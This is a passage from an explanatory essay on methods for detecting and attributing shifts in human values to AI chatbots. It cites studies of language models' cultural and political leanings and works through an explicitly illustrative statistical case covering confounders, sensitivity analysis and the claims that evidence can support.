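For AI, a predicted pattern would state beforehand which values should change, in which direction and in whom. The closest existing work concerns words, and applying the idea to values is an analogy. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had GPT models edit human texts and scored 3,535 words by how much the models favoured them. They then tracked those words in unscripted science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 highest-scoring words, 28 became more common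 after ChatGPT's release, relative to a synthetic control made from other words. The effect was weaker for lower-scoring words, and it did not appear when the researchers replaced the release date with 28 earlier dates.

They also ran an experiment with 496 people, in which a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. This agrees with the result from their other, very different method.

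But the words that chatbots avoid did not become rarer, so only half of the obvious prediction came true. Part of the pattern also faded. "Delve" rose to about 44% above its control, then fell below the control as people came to see the word as a sign of AI and newer models stopped favouring it. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. A pattern in values could partly fade for similar reasons.

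### What chatbots' answers favour

Inglehart and Welzel found that answers to the World Values Survey vary mainly along two dimensions. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put personal autonomy first. Everyday advice can differ along both. For example, a chatbot might offer a grieving person the comfort of faith or observe that healing takes time.

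Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers to ordinary requests. In every country, people's preferences varied widely along both dimensions, from traditional to secular and from security-minded to self-expressive. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in an area that contained only 41% of people's scores. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers. These figures are approximate because another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

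*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar result. Five GPT models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever cultural context the prompt specified.

Chatbots may also favour the status quo. Researchers at the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots policy dilemmas, such as whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration. The chatbots recommended a policy about 70% of the time when it was already in force, and about 34% of the time when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). If users picked up this preference, AI would slow some changes in public opinion.

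These findings suggest a first draft of a pattern, which the table sets against a rival explanation.

| What to compare | If AI is the cause | If education and prosperity are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience and religion, among people who use chatbots in English | Lose importance | Lose importance |
| The same values, among people who use chatbots in Hindi | Change less, or gain importance | Lose importance |
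| Existing policies and identical new proposals | Existing policies gain support | No particular change |
| Timing | Trend bends after 2022 and perhaps after model updates | Steady trend |

The first row can't separate the two explanations, because chatbots' answers in English resemble views that were already spreading among educated people in the West, where support for obedience was falling long before ChatGPT. AI might also amplify a trend it didn't start, as Anderson and colleagues suggest for vocabulary. The Hindi row is more like the stratosphere, because the two explanations predict different results there. It is weak evidence for now, since only some models behaved this way and many Indians use chatbots in English.

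Chatbots also adapt to their users. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the language of a question can steer a model towards a particular country's opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT study, where cultural context made no difference, though naming a culture and writing in its language are different ways to steer a model. If chatbots mostly give people their own country's views, AI would reinforce national differences, and there would be no common change across countries to look for.

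The pattern also depends on the model and the wording of the question. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, tested PaLM, an older Google model, on a question about having gay neighbours. Its answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam. LaMDA, another Google model, gave different answers to a question about the importance of family after small changes in wording.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same political scale as American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal answers on some topics offset strongly conservative answers on others. A predicted pattern of AI influence based on one overall left–right score would therefore miss most of the effects these models might have. The results describe particular versions of the models,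 so they may not hold after an update.

A more serious difficulty is that people may not adopt the views that chatbots express. In the same paper, conversations moved people's attitudes by more than 10 points when the researchers told the model to argue for one side. When the models answered naturally, the researchers detected no persuasive effect and could rule out any effect large enough for them to consider meaningful. One conversation about policy is a poor guide to the effects of years of advice about family and work. Still, a pattern in chatbots' answers only suggests where to look for changes in values, and researchers have to test whether people's views change.

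### The invented case

Suppose that between 2018 and 2028, support for obedience as an important quality in a child falls by 9 percentage points in 20 countries where most adults use chatbots. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The investigator first checks the ordinary causes.

- Observed fall: 9 points
- After subtracting 3 points for generational turnover: 6 points
- After subtracting 1 point for a switch from interviewers to self-completion: 5 points
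- After subtracting the 3-point fall in 20 less exposed countries, adjusted in the same way: 2 points

The 5-point fall is a detected shift. With the sampling error and national drift assumed in the earlier country comparison, its standard error is about 0.9 points, which gives a range of about 3.3 to 6.7 points. The investigator would still need a later survey to confirm that the shift lasts.

The 2-point difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.2, so its 95% confidence interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.2, or about −0.4 to 4.4 points. National drift alone could have produced a difference of this size, so the investigator cannot attribute any of the shift to AI.

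The investigator also cannot conclude that AI had no effect. If the effect is proportional to use, then at the levels of AI use assumed earlier (60% and 30% of people), the 2-point difference is only half of AI's effect in the more exposed countries. The best estimate of the whole effect would be 4 of the 5 points, with a range from about −1 to 9. The data are therefore compatible with AI having caused none of the shift or all of it.

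The adjustments can also hide an effect of AI. If AI mainly changes people who are growing up, it may have caused part of the 3 points attributed to turnover. Suppose those 3 points arose because 15% of adults were replaced over the decade, and the newcomers were 20 points less likely to choose obedience than the people who died. If that gap had been only 14 points before chatbots, the same turnover with the old gap would explain 2.1 points, leaving 0.9 unexplained. The investigator should therefore calculate the turnover adjustment from the gap between generations before AI, in both groups of countries.

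### Evidence that would change the verdict

Increasing each group to 46 countries would reduce the standard error to about 0.8. The same 2-point difference would then have a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which excludes zero.

Few investigators can find 92 countries, but they can look at more questions. Climate scientists estimate the strength, or amplitude, of a whole predicted pattern and compare it with the strength they expected (IPCC, 2007). In the table, "chatbot lean" is how much more often chatbots chose an answer than the public did before AI. The last column shows how much more support for that answer changed in the exposed countries.

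| Illustrative numbers | Chatbot lean | Extra change in exposed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | −30 points | −2.0 points |
| Religion is very important | −20 | −1.0 |
| Divorce is acceptable | +25 | +1.5 |
| Children should learn independence | +10 | +0.5 |
| Children should learn thrift | 0 | +0.3 |

The amplitude is the slope of the line through zero that best fits the two columns:

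amplitude = sum of (lean × change) / sum of (lean²) = 122.5 / 2,025 = 0.06

For every 10 points of lean, support moved about 0.6 points further in the exposed countries. If each change has a standard error of 1.2 and the errors are independent, the range for that estimate is 0.1 to 1.1 points. The five questions together would then provide evidence that could not come from the obedience question alone.

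However, errors on such questions are rarely independent. A country that becomes less religious for reasons specific to it will probably also become more accepting of divorce. If errors in the direction of the pattern correlate at 0.5, the range widens to between −0.2 and 1.4, which now includes zero. Even a clear amplitude would not rule out education as the explanation, because education could move these answers in the same direction. The investigator would need the Hindi comparison or a bend at the right time to tell the two explanations apart.

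Experiments provide a check on the size of the effect. If AI use differs by 30 percentage points between the groups and there is no spillover, a 2-point difference means that AI moved its users by about 6.7 points, or 0.17 SD. Kalla's hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD in eight weeks. Repeated effects of that size would add up to 0.17 SD only if they all went in one direction and about 80% of the effect carried over from each eight-week period to the next. One-off persuasion experiments suggest that much less carries over. The country comparison would therefore be hard to reconcile with the experiments, unless everyday advice has more lasting effects than political argument or the change spreads between people.

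### How large would a hidden cause have to be?

Suppose the investigator does find 46 countries for each group, and the range is 0.4 to 3.6 points. Something other than AI might still have changed faster in the exposed countries. Sensitivity analysis is a way to calculate how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result.

In the simplest version, the difference a hidden cause produces between the groups equals its effect on the people it reaches multiplied by the extra share of people it reaches in the exposed countries. The table shows which combinations of effect and extra share would explain the whole 2 points.

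| Effect of the hidden cause on people it reaches (illustrative) | Extra share it must reach in exposed countries |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 percentage points |
| 10 points | 20 percentage points |
| 5 points | 40 percentage points |
| 2 points | 100 percentage points |

If heavy social media use lowers support for obedience by 5 points, the share of adults who use it heavily would have to rise 40 percentage points more in the exposed countries than elsewhere to explain the whole estimated effect. The investigator can check whether that happened. A hidden cause that explained only 0.4 points would be enough to bring zero back into the range.

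Parallel trends before a change are reassuring but not conclusive. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) illustrates this with the heights of boys and girls, which rise together until about age 13 and then diverge. Jewish boys have bar mitzvahs at that age, but the ceremony doesn't cause the divergence. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) therefore allows the trends to differ after the change, but limits the difference based on how much they differed before it. One such limit is a chosen multiple, *M*, of the largest earlier difference in trends.

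Suppose that in three earlier decades, the changes in the two groups differed by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 points. In a rough version of the method, which ignores the uncertainty in those earlier figures, the investigator widens the range by *M* × 0.8 at each end. The lower end reaches zero when *M* = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so a hidden divergence half as large as the worst earlier one would be enough to undo the result. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) points out that researchers may prefer to use the average earlier difference, here 0.4, which gives *M* = 1. Either way, the sort of divergence that had happened before could undermine a claim that AI contributed.

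Studies that compare AI users with non-users often report a ratio instead, and for these researchers can calculate an E-value. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, explain it as the weakest hidden cause that could account for the result. For a ratio *RR* above 1,

E = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

If users were twice as likely as non-users to reject obedience, E would be 2 + √2, or 3.4. To account for all of that difference, a hidden trait would have to be associated with both AI use and rejecting obedience by a ratio of at least 3.4 each, beyond everything the researchers had already adjusted for. In the invented case, suppose support ended at 41% and would have been 43% without AI. The ratio is 43/41 = 1.05, and E is about 1.3. Researchers can also calculate E for the end of the range nearest to no effect, as *Coordinated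 outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* does. With the original 20 countries in each group, the range includes no effect, so E for that end is 1, and no hidden trait is needed to explain the result.

### What each claim needs

The table puts possible claims in order of strength. Each one needs the evidence for the claims above it as well as its own.

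| Claim | Evidence it needs | The invented case, with 20 countries in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The answers changed | Two surveys with the same wording, and a difference larger than sampling error | Supported |
| Values shifted (detection) | Corrections for survey method, machine answers, turnover and past drift; related questions that moved too; a later survey showing that the change lasted | Mostly supported, but without a later survey |
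| The shift is consistent with an effect of AI | More change where exposure is greater, in a direction predicted beforehand | Weakly supported |
| AI contributed to the shift (attribution) | A range that excludes zero, a pattern that fits AI better than its rivals, and a result that survives plausible hidden causes | Not supported |
| AI caused about this much of the shift | Separate methods that agree on the size, a stated counterfactual and an allowance for spillover | Not supported |

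The difference between the third and fourth claims matters most, because readers often take "consistent with" to mean "caused by". Many other causes may fit the same change equally well.

Researchers will disagree about whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient, and no formula can settle that. The IPCC also relies on expert judgement at this stage. Its assessors decide how likely an explanation is, considering how many studies support it and whether other explanations remain, then lower that likelihood to allow for uncertainties the studies did not cover. When the evidence only just supports a claim, researchers studying values could similarly make the weaker claim above it in the table.

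### Questions to ask about a published claim

Someone reading a headline such as "Chatbots are making us less religious" can learn a lot from a few questions.

- **Who chose the question, and when?** If the investigator in the invented case had looked through 200 unrelated survey questions for the biggest difference between the groups, chance alone would typically have produced one of about 3.5 points. The 2-point difference means something only if the investigator chose obedience in advance.
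- **Did the study measure a value?** A change in vocabulary, in messages to a chatbot or in support for one policy may not involve any change in values.
- **Did the survey change?** A new method, a new translation or respondents who used chatbots could have moved the answers.
- **What was the comparison?** The researchers should say whether they mean a world without AI or one with a different chatbot, and how much AI the comparison group used.
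- **What is the range?** A study that finds no effect should report which effects it could have detected.
- **What else could explain it?** The researchers should say how strong a hidden cause would have to be, and whether any known change in those countries was that strong.
- **What result would have counted against AI?** If a fall in religious belief would have shown that AI was persuasive, and no fall would have shown that AI was holding people back, the study could not have tested either claim.
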